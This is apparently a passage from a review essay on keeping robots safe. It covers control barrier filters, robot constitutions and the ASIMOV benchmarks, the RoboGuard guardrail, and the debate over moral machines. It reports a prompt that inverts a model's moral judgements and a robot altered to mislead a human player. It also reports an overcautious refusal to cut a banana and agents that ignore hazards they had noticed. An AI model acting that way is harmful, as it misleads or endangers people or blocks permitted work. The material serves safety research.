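Here u_proposed is the command from the robot's policy, and u is the command the filter sends on. The distance from the limit is h, which is positive while the robot is within the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. Its rate of change, dh/dt, depends on u. The constant α sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. The general method allows other increasing functions of h in place of αh, but the linear version is easy to calculate by hand, and recent papers such as *Representing Differential Inclusions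 as Monads* (2026) also use it.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.5. When the robot approaches at speed v, h shrinks at the same rate, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −α(d − 0.5), or

v ≤ α(d − 0.5)

With α = 2 per second, the cap is 2 × 1.0 = 2 m/s at a distance of 1.5 m and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m. The table shows how the cap changes with α.

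| Distance from the person | Cap with α = 1 | Cap with α = 2 | Cap with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 1 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 0.6 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy proposes a steady 1 m/s and α is 2, the filter does not change the command until the robot is 1 m from the person. It then slows the robot so that the margin above 50 cm shrinks as 0.5e^(−2t) metres. The robot is 57 cm from the person after one second and 51 cm after two, and in theory it never quite reaches 50 cm.

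Ames and colleagues prove in general that a robot that starts within the limit stays within it, provided that some command always satisfies the condition and that the controller and h are mathematically well behaved. The condition also helps if noise pushes the robot over the limit. Beyond the limit, h is negative, so −αh is positive and the filter has to choose a command that makes h rise again.

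Someone has to choose α, and the choice affects how the robot treats people. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that ranges from permissive to early intervention. A low α makes the robot slow down early and take longer to bring the tea, while a high α lets it approach fast and brake late. To stay on the speed cap as it slows, the robot must decelerate at α times its current speed. At 1 m/s, that is 2 m/s² with α = 2, but 10 m/s² with α = 10, which is about the acceleration of gravity and far too hard for a robot carrying a full cup.

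The person may also be moving. If they walk towards the robot at 1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away, the distance is shrinking too fast, and with α = 2 the robot has to back away at 0.8 m/s. If there is a wall behind it, no command satisfies the condition. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies conflicts between safety limits and what the motors can do, and gives tests for systems with linear equations of motion that can show in advance that the filter will always have a valid command. A filter that fails such a test needs a separate fallback.

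Engineers disagree about which design moves more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a Simplex switch can flip rapidly back and forth at the boundary, and recommend filters as smoother. Jäger and colleagues make the same complaint about filters, because small fluctuations near the limit can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both concerns are plausible, so either design could make a robot jerk and spill tea. Much probably depends on how noisy the sensors are.

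### Guarding a whole arm

A robot's hand can avoid a glass while its forearm knocks the glass over. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends the safety filter to most of the arm without retraining π0.5, the vision-language-action model that controls the robot.

At the start of each task, a vision-language model names the object to avoid, a detector finds it in the camera images, and the software fits an ellipsoid around it. Five more ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and h measures the separation between each of them and the hazard. The filter searches twenty times a second for the smallest change to the commanded motion that satisfies all five conditions. Every fifth step, the software tracks the hazard in the camera image and moves its ellipsoid to match.

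Agarwal tested the filter in simulation under six conditions, with 624 runs of each. The hazard stood still in one condition and moved at 5 centimetres per second in the others. A run counted as a collision if the hazard was more than a millimetre from where it should have been. Agarwal also tried the filter on a small physical robot arm while someone carried the hazard across its path.

| Result | Policy alone | With the filter |
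|---|---|---|
| Simulation: collision | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulation: collision with recorded contact | 53.9% | 13.2% |
| Simulation: task completed | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Simulation: task completed without a collision | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real arm: touched the hazard | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real arm: task completed | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The filter helps a great deal, and in simulation it only slightly reduces the number of completed tasks. In a separate test with stationary hazards, extending coverage from the gripper to the wrist and forearm cut the share of runs with a collision from 31.3% to 25.2%. That still falls far short of a theorem guaranteeing that the robot never crosses the limit.

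Poor perception explains only part of the gap. The filter had collisions in 22.4% of runs in the condition where the hazard moved 30 centimetres away, and still had them in 18.4% when Agarwal gave it the hazard's exact shape and movement. The theorem assumes a fixed hazard, exact measurements and continuous control, none of which the real system has. Its formula also has no term for the hazard's speed, although a person reaching for a cup moves much faster than 5 centimetres per second. Agarwal therefore presents the reduction in collisions as an experimental finding, not a guarantee.

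The most worrying detail is that when no command satisfies all five conditions, the software logs the problem and carries out the policy's original command. A product would need a tested fallback for this case, and Agarwal lists safe fallback behaviour as future work.

The filter's calculation is small, but it relies on a larger system. In six of 624 runs, the vision-language model used a wrong name and the filter guarded the wrong object. A proof about the filter would not rule out such errors, so an engineer would also have to show that the model and the detector are reliable. This is harder for newer filters that take their constraints in words.

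### Missions tested before launch

The Naval Postgraduate School's work applies the idea of settling ethics in advance to whole missions. The control system in the 2013 paper has the usual three layers, modelled on the crew of a naval vessel. The top layer chooses the next goal based only on whether the last one succeeded, failed or could not continue without breaking an ethical constraint.

In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle searches area A, takes a sample there, searches area B, meets a second vehicle and goes to a recovery position. If the first search fails, the vehicle skips the sample. If it cannot get a sample, it goes straight to the recovery position. The branches allow only 18 sequences of success and failure, so a person can try every one before launch. Brutzman and colleagues note that this works as long as the mission has no loops and is reasonably simple.

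In these tests, a human tester plays the part of the vehicle. The software issues an order such as "Search Area A!", asks whether the search succeeded and moves to the next goal. The version with ethical constraints first asks whether the vehicle can carry out each order ethically. In one run, the tester answers no for Area A, and the software moves on to Area B. The tester answers no again, and the mission aborts.

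The constraint printed with that test sends the vehicle from area A to goal 4. In the original mission orders, goal 4 is the meeting with the second vehicle, and area B is goal 3. The goals may have different numbers in the ethical version. If not, the mismatch supports the method, because anyone can find it by comparing the orders with the test log.

Every ethical question, such as "Is the vehicle outside the hazardous area?", must have a yes-or-no answer that a supervisor, a simulation or the vehicle's sensors can supply. When the mission's planners cannot settle a case beforehand, the vehicle abandons the mission or refers the decision to its commanders. Brutzman and colleagues give the example of an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve where the vehicle may not go. Once the testing is complete, a senior mission specialist approves the orders and can reasonably accept legal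 responsibility for errors in them.

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, give ethical constraints a branch separate from ordinary failure because the right response is often different. A permanent engine failure may end a mission, while a constraint may rule out only one area. They also translate missions into a formal model so that software can check that the vehicle is capable of every goal and that no possible course of the mission breaks a constraint.

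The model used for that check assumes that the vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a constraint, as the 2022 paper acknowledges. Ethical governors have the same weakness. The navy group has taken underwater vehicles to sea, but in the 2013 tests of the ethical checks, a person at a keyboard supplied the answers.

The underwater setting also makes the problem easier. Brutzman and colleagues point out that it contains few civilians and that charts show most of the seabed's infrastructure. A care home is full of people, whose movements can't be charted in advance.

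### What the limits leave out

The main objection is that a distance limit doesn't cover the heat of the tea or the resident's refusal. Adding a temperature sensor would address only the heat. A robot could offer the same cup to a woman who has already said no three times, and the filter would pass every command as long as the arm moved slowly and kept its distance.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe a trade-off between the range of behaviour a guardrail covers and the strength of its enforcement. Their own systems hold conversations, including in autism therapy at home and with distressed pupils in schools, where the same reply can support one person and harm another. They admire how roboticists enforce limits from outside the controller, but argue that fixed rules alone cannot handle such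 cases. They instead use a second model to check each proposed reply, and accept that this offers no absolute guarantee.

Supporters of the small monitor can reply that limits on where and for what the robot is used should cover these cases. Auto GCAS, for example, does not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could do more harm than good. A care home could let its robot carry only lidded drinks below a set temperature, put them only on a table, and serve only residents on a list that the nurses keep. If a resident refuses a drink or asks for an open cup, the robot calls a carer. The robot can check the list, the lid, the temperature and the distance without anyone having to teach it what consent means. Measurable limits also suit safety standards, which grade such checks by performance level.

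This is a strong reply for a machine with one job, but deciding in advance disadvantages the resident whose hands shake, who understands the risk and wants her tea in an open cup. The robot will never bring it to her, because the care home has made that choice for everyone on the list. A carer can bring the cup during the day, but at night, when one carer covers the whole floor, she may go without.

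The reply gets weaker as the robot's job gets broader. Companies promote humanoids as able to take on new tasks from a spoken instruction, but each new task needs its own limits before anyone can rely on the monitor. Staff also have to keep to the limits. If a nurse starts sending the robot out with open cups, the monitor will still enforce the half-metre distance set for cups with lids.

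## The case for letting an AI model judge the situation

A safety monitor enforces only the limits people set in advance, and there are too many everyday hazards to list. A robot shouldn't leave a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, carry a full wine glass on its side or point a knife at anyone. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call this semantic safety in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The danger depends on what the objects are and who is present, and measurements of distance and speed capture very little of that.

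Models trained on human text and images already recognise most of these hazards. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo questions based on hospital injury reports. Each model agreed with human judgements about 90% of the time without any rules to guide it. Supporters therefore want to show a model the scene and the planned action, and let it decide whether to veto the action.

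### Rules that a model writes and amends

A robot constitution is a set of rules in plain language that a model applies to the scene in front of the robot. Developers put the rules at the start of the model's prompt, add a camera image and the proposed action, and ask whether the action violates the constitution. The model can also give a reason, cite a rule and suggest a safer action. In one example, a robot chef was told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. Gemini 1.5 Pro reported a violation, cited the rule about fire hazards and suggested turning off the stove first.

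Sermanet and colleagues argue that the rules are still useful even if some models already have this common sense, because knowledge varies between models and the smaller ones fast enough for a robot may lack safety knowledge. People can also read and edit a constitution, as they can SLEEC rules, to suit the robot's workplace. A factory might add a rule that the robot freezes whenever someone is near, which would make a hospital robot useless.

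The team generated its rules from pictures, starting with harmless frames from videos of everyday tasks in homes and offices. Gemini proposed a change that would make each scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then generated several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. The contexts matter because cutting up a table with a chainsaw would be alarming if a robot butler did it, but reasonable for a demolition robot.

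This produced thousands of overlapping rules. Software then assembled a constitution by going through them one at a time and keeping a rule only if it covered something new and did not conflict with the rules already chosen.

The team also automated the search for exceptions. A language model generates a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule, and repeats the process with the amended version. For instance, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could rule out life-saving surgery, so the amendment lets the robot minimise harm instead. Each round is much like adding an UNLESS clause to a SLEEC rule, except that a model generates the exception.

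### What the ASIMOV scores measure

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure how often a model's judgements match people's. Some questions use the altered pictures. Others draw on a US system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospital emergency departments, and a third group poses ethical dilemmas. In one injury question, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline and the instruction is to forget the guard. The team also wrote a few questions by hand that can't be answered without the picture, since an instruction such as "place finger under this" may be harmless or dangerous depending on what is shown.

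The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match the human labels, so guessing scores about 50%. The team tested each constitution in two modes. In normal mode, the model judged the instructions. In adversary mode, the team used a prompt to reverse the model's sense of good and bad but told it to keep obeying its constitution. This shows how much of the result depends on the rules themselves. These are some of the scores for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

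| Rules given to the model | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

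The rise from 68.7% to 80.6% is the team's main example of what amending can do, but about two-thirds of it comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, which is closer to how a care home would use the robot, the original 32 rules did worse than no rules, and the amended version did only 3.1 percentage points better than no rules. Even that comparison is uneven, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which Sermanet and colleagues consider more ambiguous than whether it breaks a rule.

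Amending also made Asimov's laws worse, and it lengthens constitutions. Five rounds expanded the 32 rules from about 3,000 characters to 34,000. The best constitution in the table has nearly 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and a nurse won't read that much to find out why the robot refused a request. The team found a better compromise in 32 rules derived from science fiction, which averaged 82.3% with about 12,500 characters.

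Sermanet and colleagues tested the model live on a video call, where people showed it objects and asked whether they could use them in a certain way. It allowed a knife on a banana and objected to a knife on a hand. On another occasion, it refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, on the ground that an egg is a living thing. The team counts the banana refusal as a failure of common sense but regards the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

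### From questions to robots

Google DeepMind has since made this kind of judgement part of its robot systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a planning model that reasons explicitly about safety violations as part of a layered safety mechanism. The company compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. In an example from the company, the model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk of a shock and picks 3.5 seconds as the last moment to step in.

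The second version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, tests such abilities directly. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, used it to compare the leading models of September 2025. It has three parts:

- **Injuries described in text (319 scenarios).** GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less reliable about actions. The top scores were 74% for judging whether a given action would raise or lower the risk, and 66% for how severe the injury would be afterwards.
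- **Short generated videos (287).** Claude's accuracy at recognising risks was 27% lower than with text, and GPT-5's was 40% lower. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment for a useful intervention within half a second of the human answer in 56% of videos.
- **Limits of the robot's body (164 pictures).** A model receives a limit such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and points to the objects that the robot may handle. The models pointed to at least one forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases.

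The first result supports the view well, but a run-time check has to judge actions from camera images, and the models score lower on that task. The smaller, faster models that a robot could run on board generally did worse than the large ones.

Training helped with the robot's physical limits. Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini Robotics planning model on just 200 further examples, in which the model lists every object and marks each as allowed or forbidden before pointing. It then had the lowest violation rate of any model they tested, and its written reasoning was half as long. Such reasoning may not be the real cause of a decision, which is a separate problem for anyone who reads the log.

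Gemini Robotics ER 2, the July 2026 planning model, follows safety instructions and detects people better than its predecessor. Hansen and Xu add that when the model halts a humanoid because someone is nearby, it resumes work only once the area is clear. Parada introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark with the model to test, among other things, whether it keeps monitoring the robot's surroundings.

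Google DeepMind is more cautious about where customers should rely on this. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), advises against using the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. Serving tea in a care home would probably count as safety-critical, at least for a resident who could scald herself.

### RoboGuard

A constitution leaves the verdict to the model. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues introduced in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), has a model interpret the rules and leaves the verdict to formal logic. It works as follows:

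1. People write general safety rules, such as "do not harm anyone", before the robot starts work.
2. The robot supplies a map of its surroundings that lists the rooms, the objects and how they connect.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map, and works out what the rules mean in this place. It writes the result as constraints in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "until". This model is shielded: it never receives the user's instruction, so nobody can talk it into weaker constraints.
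4. The robot's ordinary planner, which does receive the instruction, proposes a plan.
5. Software converts the constraints into an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted moves, and traces the plan through it. A plan that never makes a forbidden move goes ahead.
6. If the plan fails, the software replaces it with one that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to what the user wanted.

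Suppose the map shows a wet floor in the east corridor. The model might turn a rule against causing injuries into the constraint "always stay out of the east corridor". If the planner proposes to carry the tea that way, the automaton rejects the move and the planner switches to the west corridor. The model had to identify the danger of carrying hot tea across a wet floor, but checking the route against the constraint takes no judgement.

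In their own tests under deliberate misuse, Ravichandran and colleagues cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92% to below 2.5%, without reducing its performance on safe ones. Their formal guarantee applies to the check in the last two steps, so it assumes the model wrote the right constraints.

In the tea case, shielding also prevents the model that writes the constraints from taking the resident's choice into account. If she says she knows the tea could burn her and wants the open cup anyway, her words come in through the same channel as any other instruction. The model can consider her choice only if staff record it somewhere it can read.

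### A filter that takes its limits in words

RoboGuard checks plans, so it can miss a robot's forearm knocking a lamp off a table during a permitted step. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) tests an approach that falls between the AI judge and the small monitor. A person states a limit in words, such as "avoid the milk box", and a learned filter applies it to each movement, so nobody has to write a new formula or train a new filter for each object.

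The filter builds on the idea of a recoverable state. As in the standard safety filter, h is the robot's margin, here its distance from the milk box minus the minimum allowed distance. For a robot in state s, the value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of V(the state that follows a) }

If the arm is 20 centimetres short of the limit, h is 20 centimetres. If it is moving so fast that it would end up 5 centimetres over the limit even with its best braking, V is −5 centimetres, and the filter should already have intervened.

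Calculating V exactly is practical only for simple systems, so Tabbara and colleagues trained a neural network, called a critic, to estimate it. The critic receives a proposed action, the camera images, the arm's position and the sentence that states the limit. The vision-language part of π0.5, the policy in Agarwal's experiments, combines these inputs into one set of numbers. If the critic's estimate is above a small safety margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the filter samples alternatives from a second network trained to stay safe, adds slight variations on the original action, and chooses the passing option closest to the original.

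Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter in simulation, with 50 scenes for each task. In the stacking task, the sentence named the next block to pick up. The ordinary controller always went for the nearest block, which was never the right one at the start, so its scores of zero are by design.

| Result with camera images | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% |
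| Placing a block: task completed | 100% | 40% |
| Wiping a surface: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 72% |
| Wiping a surface: dirt removed | 62% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: picked up the right blocks | 0% | 80% |
| Stacking three blocks: stack completed | 0% | 52% |

The stacking results show that the words do influence the arm. In another test, the controller steered the arm towards one of two objects, and the filter let it touch an unmentioned object in 74% of runs and a forbidden one in 26%. For objects that were not in the filter's training data, the rates were 60% and 52%, a small difference.

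In the wiping tests, the robot still hit forbidden objects in most runs and barely cleaned anything. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter does not guarantee that the robot will respect a limit, and that it handles only the types of limit it was trained on. A nurse could therefore tell the robot to avoid the lamp, but she could not expect it to follow an instruction not to startle a patient.

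Tabbara and colleagues also needed examples of failure to train the critic, so they tested whether vision-language models could supply them. They showed eleven models 500 images, half of which contained a violation, such as an object the robot had moved or tipped. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly classified 95.2% of the harmless images but detected only 56.4% of the violations. Several models labelled nearly every image safe. The team used exact positions from the simulator to train the critic instead. A model asked to judge a live scene could miss violations in the same way.

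### A constitution applied to the tea

Sermanet and colleagues list 18 of the 64 rules in a generated constitution. Rule 1 puts people's safety and well-being first, rule 7 requires the robot to follow instructions carefully, and rule 17 requires consent before any action.

The best argument for this approach is that the model can respond to details nobody specified in advance. Suppose it receives these rules, a picture of the resident in her armchair and the instruction to bring her hot tea. If it detects the tremor, it can infer that she may spill the tea and suggest a cup with a lid, without anyone having to decide beforehand what size of tremor matters. It might also detect a crack in the cup or a visiting toddler reaching for the tray, neither of which is in the SLEEC tea rule.

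Suppose she declines the lid. Rule 17 favours bringing the open cup, because she has consented, and so does rule 7. Rule 1 seems to favour refusing, unless her well-being includes having her tea the way she likes it. Under a second constitution, derived from science fiction, the robot must respect people's explicit choices but also rank safety and well-being above all other goals. Under either constitution, the model has to decide what "well-being" covers, and two models could reasonably reach different answers.

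Automatic amending would probably find this problem and add an exception like "unless the person understands the risk and accepts it". A model can at least act on that exception, because it can ask her what would happen if she spilled the tea and interpret her reply. But there is little evidence that it can judge her competence well. Jindal and colleagues removed questions from ASIMOV-2.0 when their human raters disagreed too much, which makes the scores more reliable but would exclude cases like this one.

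### Whether models act on what they know

A model can give the right answer about a hazard and still fail to act on it. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) summarises several tests in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench (2024), AI agents rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. In AGENTSAFE (2025), even models that were good at perceiving the scene almost never refused.

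Supporters can reply that the agents in these tests were trying to complete a task, whereas a separate model would only have to check. Sermanet and colleagues tested such a checker on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car. Without a constitution, it caught five. It caught all seven when the prompt also told it to reason step by step and reminded it that the scene was real. With some constitutions, it caught all seven without those additions. However, the test included no safe commands, so a checker that vetoed everything would also have scored 100%.

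A correct judgement must also affect what the robot does. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then produced plans that ignored them. Tabbara and colleagues found that adding a safety instruction to a vision-language-action model's prompt can have little effect on its movements. These findings strengthen the case for a separate check that can block a command, rather than relying on the model that controls the robot to restrain itself.

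Success at a task is also a poor guide to safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against formal safety conditions. Tabletop policies that completed over 90% of their tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of runs. In a set of household tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one condition.

Some hazards appear only after a harmless task has begun. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that existing guardrails handle these badly, because they block an action and abandon the task, whereas the robot needs to remove the hazard and carry on. If the tea spills on the way, stopping leaves a puddle in the corridor. In IS-Bench, a test of 161 household scenarios of this kind, prompting agents to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

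## The case for keeping moral judgement with people

A robot may scald a resident with her tea because its AI model misjudged the scene or its written rules missed an exception. Somebody then has to answer for the injury. Her family can question the nurse who put the robot to work, and a court can order the manufacturer to pay, but punishing the robot achieves nothing. People who want to keep moral judgement out of machines therefore argue that a robot cannot bear responsibility, and that calling it ethical encourages people to trust it without good reason. They think society needs a person who answers for the machine and a record that others can use to judge what that person did.

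The common view, as *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* reports before challenging it, is that robots cannot be responsible in the way a mature human is. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* gives one reason: a virtuous person acts for the right reasons, while a machine only infers patterns of behaviour, even if the two look the same from outside. Winfield agrees about his own robot, which he calls an "ethical zombie" on Robohub. Charisi and colleagues add that a machine's motive to behave well comes from its designers, users and regulators.

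In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend ethical robots and think that regulation can fill any gap in responsibility. For example, lawmakers could make every user of a self-driving car pay into compulsory insurance, much as a dog's owner answers for a dog that she doesn't fully control. Formosa and Ryan accept that this may not satisfy people who want an individual punished. By replying this way, they also concede much of the critics' point, because a person or company still answers for the machine.

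### The arguments against moral machines

An artificial moral agent is a machine that reasons about right and wrong without a person's input at the time. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) reject all the reasons that supporters give for building such machines. Eight supporters and commentators, including Winfield, replied separately in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019).

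Supporters often say that moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals and homes. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that working in a morally charged place is different from having a moral role there. A therapy dog, for example, doesn't need ethics, and Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, only advises a human operator, who decides what to do. Fabio Fossa replies that Corti supports a task that people still do. He argues that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands over that judgement too. That seems right, but people still choose whether to automate the whole task.

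The next reason given for building moral reasoning into robots is preventing harm. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins see no need for it where safety features and sensible restrictions are enough, such as fitting lifts with door sensors and keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. They want engineers to call such machines "safe robots", because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, or when safety conflicts with a person's own choice. Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer safely continues to feed her. His example shows that a safe robot can wrong someone, but not that the robot has to work this out for itself, since a doctor could record her decision and switch the feeding off.

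Some argue that complex robots need ethics because designers cannot foresee everything they will meet. The critics reply that people can restrict where the robots operate. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but it can't hurt anyone. Formosa and Ryan object that self-driving cars would lose most of their benefit in a sealed-off space, and the same is probably true of care robots. Winfield partly agrees with the critics. He writes in Poulsen and colleagues that all robots are somewhat unpredictable around people, so complexity is no special reason to give them ethics.

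Van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether the public is supposed to trust the algorithm, the designer or the development process. They also find it inconsistent to call a machine unpredictable and ask people to trust it. Formosa and Ryan distinguish trust based on predictability from trust based on knowing why someone acts, and conclude that ethical reasoning could raise or lower either kind. Winfield doubts that ethical reasoning would do much to increase trust. He would rather have a robot that can answer a resident who asks "what would you do if I fell down?"

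The argument about misuse comes closest to the tea. Some supporters want robots that refuse immoral requests, and the critics ask what a robot should do when an elderly person at home wants a fourth glass of wine. The defenders' answers differ:

- Erica Neely thinks a care robot should probably refuse, a general-purpose robot should fetch the wine, and a robot in palliative care might fetch it too.
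- Susan and Michael Anderson would have the robot follow any instructions from the patient's doctor.
- Adam Poulsen ranks wellbeing above pleasure.
- Formosa and Ryan say that a human relative should usually bring the drink, out of respect for the person's autonomy.

Each answer is sensible, but the spread supports the critics, who were arguing that the right response is often unclear.

Some supporters of moral machines expect them to reason better than people, free of bias and fatigue. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that "better" assumes a known standard of moral truth, that good judgement may need emotions, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill seriously, but point out that a driver in a sudden crash acts on instinct, whereas a car might have time to weigh the options. Supporters' last argument is that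 building moral machines teaches us about morality. The critics doubt this, because people don't reason by applying ethical theories. The Andersons answer by citing a previously unstated principle of medical ethics that they claim to have extracted from experts' judgements using machine learning.

van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude by asking for a moratorium on selling robots that claim ethical reasoning skills. Winfield called this premature in 2019, because such robots existed only as laboratory prototypes. That reply has aged, now that commercial planning models refuse unsafe requests. Their makers call this safety, however, so a ban on robots that claim to be ethical might not touch them.

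### One changed line

Winfield also gave the critics some of their best evidence. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) built a robot that helps someone win a game, then altered it to compete with her or make her lose. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played the human. The floor had two buttons, and standing on the correct one earned a reward. The experimenters told the helper which button was correct, while the player set off towards one without knowing.

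About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where it and the player would end up after each, on the assumption that the player always follows a pointing arm. It then scored both final positions by their distance d from the wrong button:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

With d in metres, standing on the wrong button scores 0.08 and standing at least 0.75 metres away scores above 0.99, and one more line of code determined whose score counted.

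| Version | What the robot maximises | Player heads for the correct button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's score | Does not interfere | Waves and points to the correct button |
| Competitive | Its own score | Walks to the correct button itself | Walks to the correct button itself |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's score | Points to the wrong button | Does nothing |

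Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent unethical robots. They consider making each robot confirm its rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails, but doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They still favour building ethical robots, provided laws govern their use and people remain responsible for them.

Any controller can be altered, so the experiment may prove less than it seems. For example, the safety filter caps a robot's approach speed at α(d − 0.5), where d is the robot's current distance from a person in metres. Reversing the sign of the filter's margin turns this cap into a minimum. With α = 2, a robot 1.5 m away would then have to approach at 2 m/s or more. Sermanet and colleagues reversed an AI model's judgements of good and bad with only a prompt.

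Winfield answers, in Poulsen and colleagues, that ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because their rules occupy a few lines of code and the results of tampering are so dangerous. But a few lines are as easy to inspect as they are to change, and a single trial with the player heading for the wrong button would tell the three versions apart. The danger is a better argument. A robot with a reversed distance filter can ram someone, but it can't mislead her, because it has no model of what she wants or whose advice she follows. The helper had such a model, and the aggressive version used it against the player. But a sales robot or a companion robot might have one too, without any ethical rules. The experiment therefore supports strict control over who can edit a robot that models people, and a record of every edit, but it doesn't show that adding ethical rules makes such a robot worse.

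### Arkin's responsibility advisor

Arkin's group tried to combine rules inside the robot with a person who takes responsibility for them. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a "responsibility advisor" that works alongside the group's ethical governor for armed robots. Before a mission, the operator logs in with a name, a military ID and the date of their last training. The advisor presents each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one at a time. It then lists any prohibitions that have changed since that training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

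If the governor blocks an attack and the operator wants to overrule it, the advisor displays every prohibition the attack would break, with the reasoning behind each and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator can also look up the relevant law of war, and must tick off each violation before the software lifts that constraint. The override needs separate authorisation from two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, whereas one person can stop the robot from firing without giving a reason. The system logs the override and immediately notifies legal counsel and higher authorities, including international ones. From then on, the robot counts as an extension of the soldier, and the people who ordered the override take full responsibility.

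In the published logic, an override reverses the governor's current decision. If an operator pressed it to stop an attack just after the governor had withdrawn permission, the override would restore permission unless the two-person rule prevented it. Elsewhere in the paper, the stop sets permission to "false", which is safer.

Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out overrides that permit firing, so that the robot can err only by holding fire. They had built only part of the advisor. In their feasibility test, an experimenter played a new user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions for two scenarios. They were still studying whether it changes what operators decide. It may not, because people sometimes tick boxes without reading them.

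The scheme would need changes for a care home. A carer alone on the night shift has no second person to authorise serving tea in an open cup. The resident arguably has the best claim to overrule the robot, but has no place in Arkin's chain of command.

### Decisions too fast to approve

In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) argues that a human's decision must take precedence over the machine's. But when a robot acts quickly, nobody has time to make that decision. Formosa and Ryan argue that a car braking in an emergency cannot wait for a person. Ben Byford, in Poulsen and colleagues, cites research suggesting that passengers in self-driving cars won't stay alert enough to take over.

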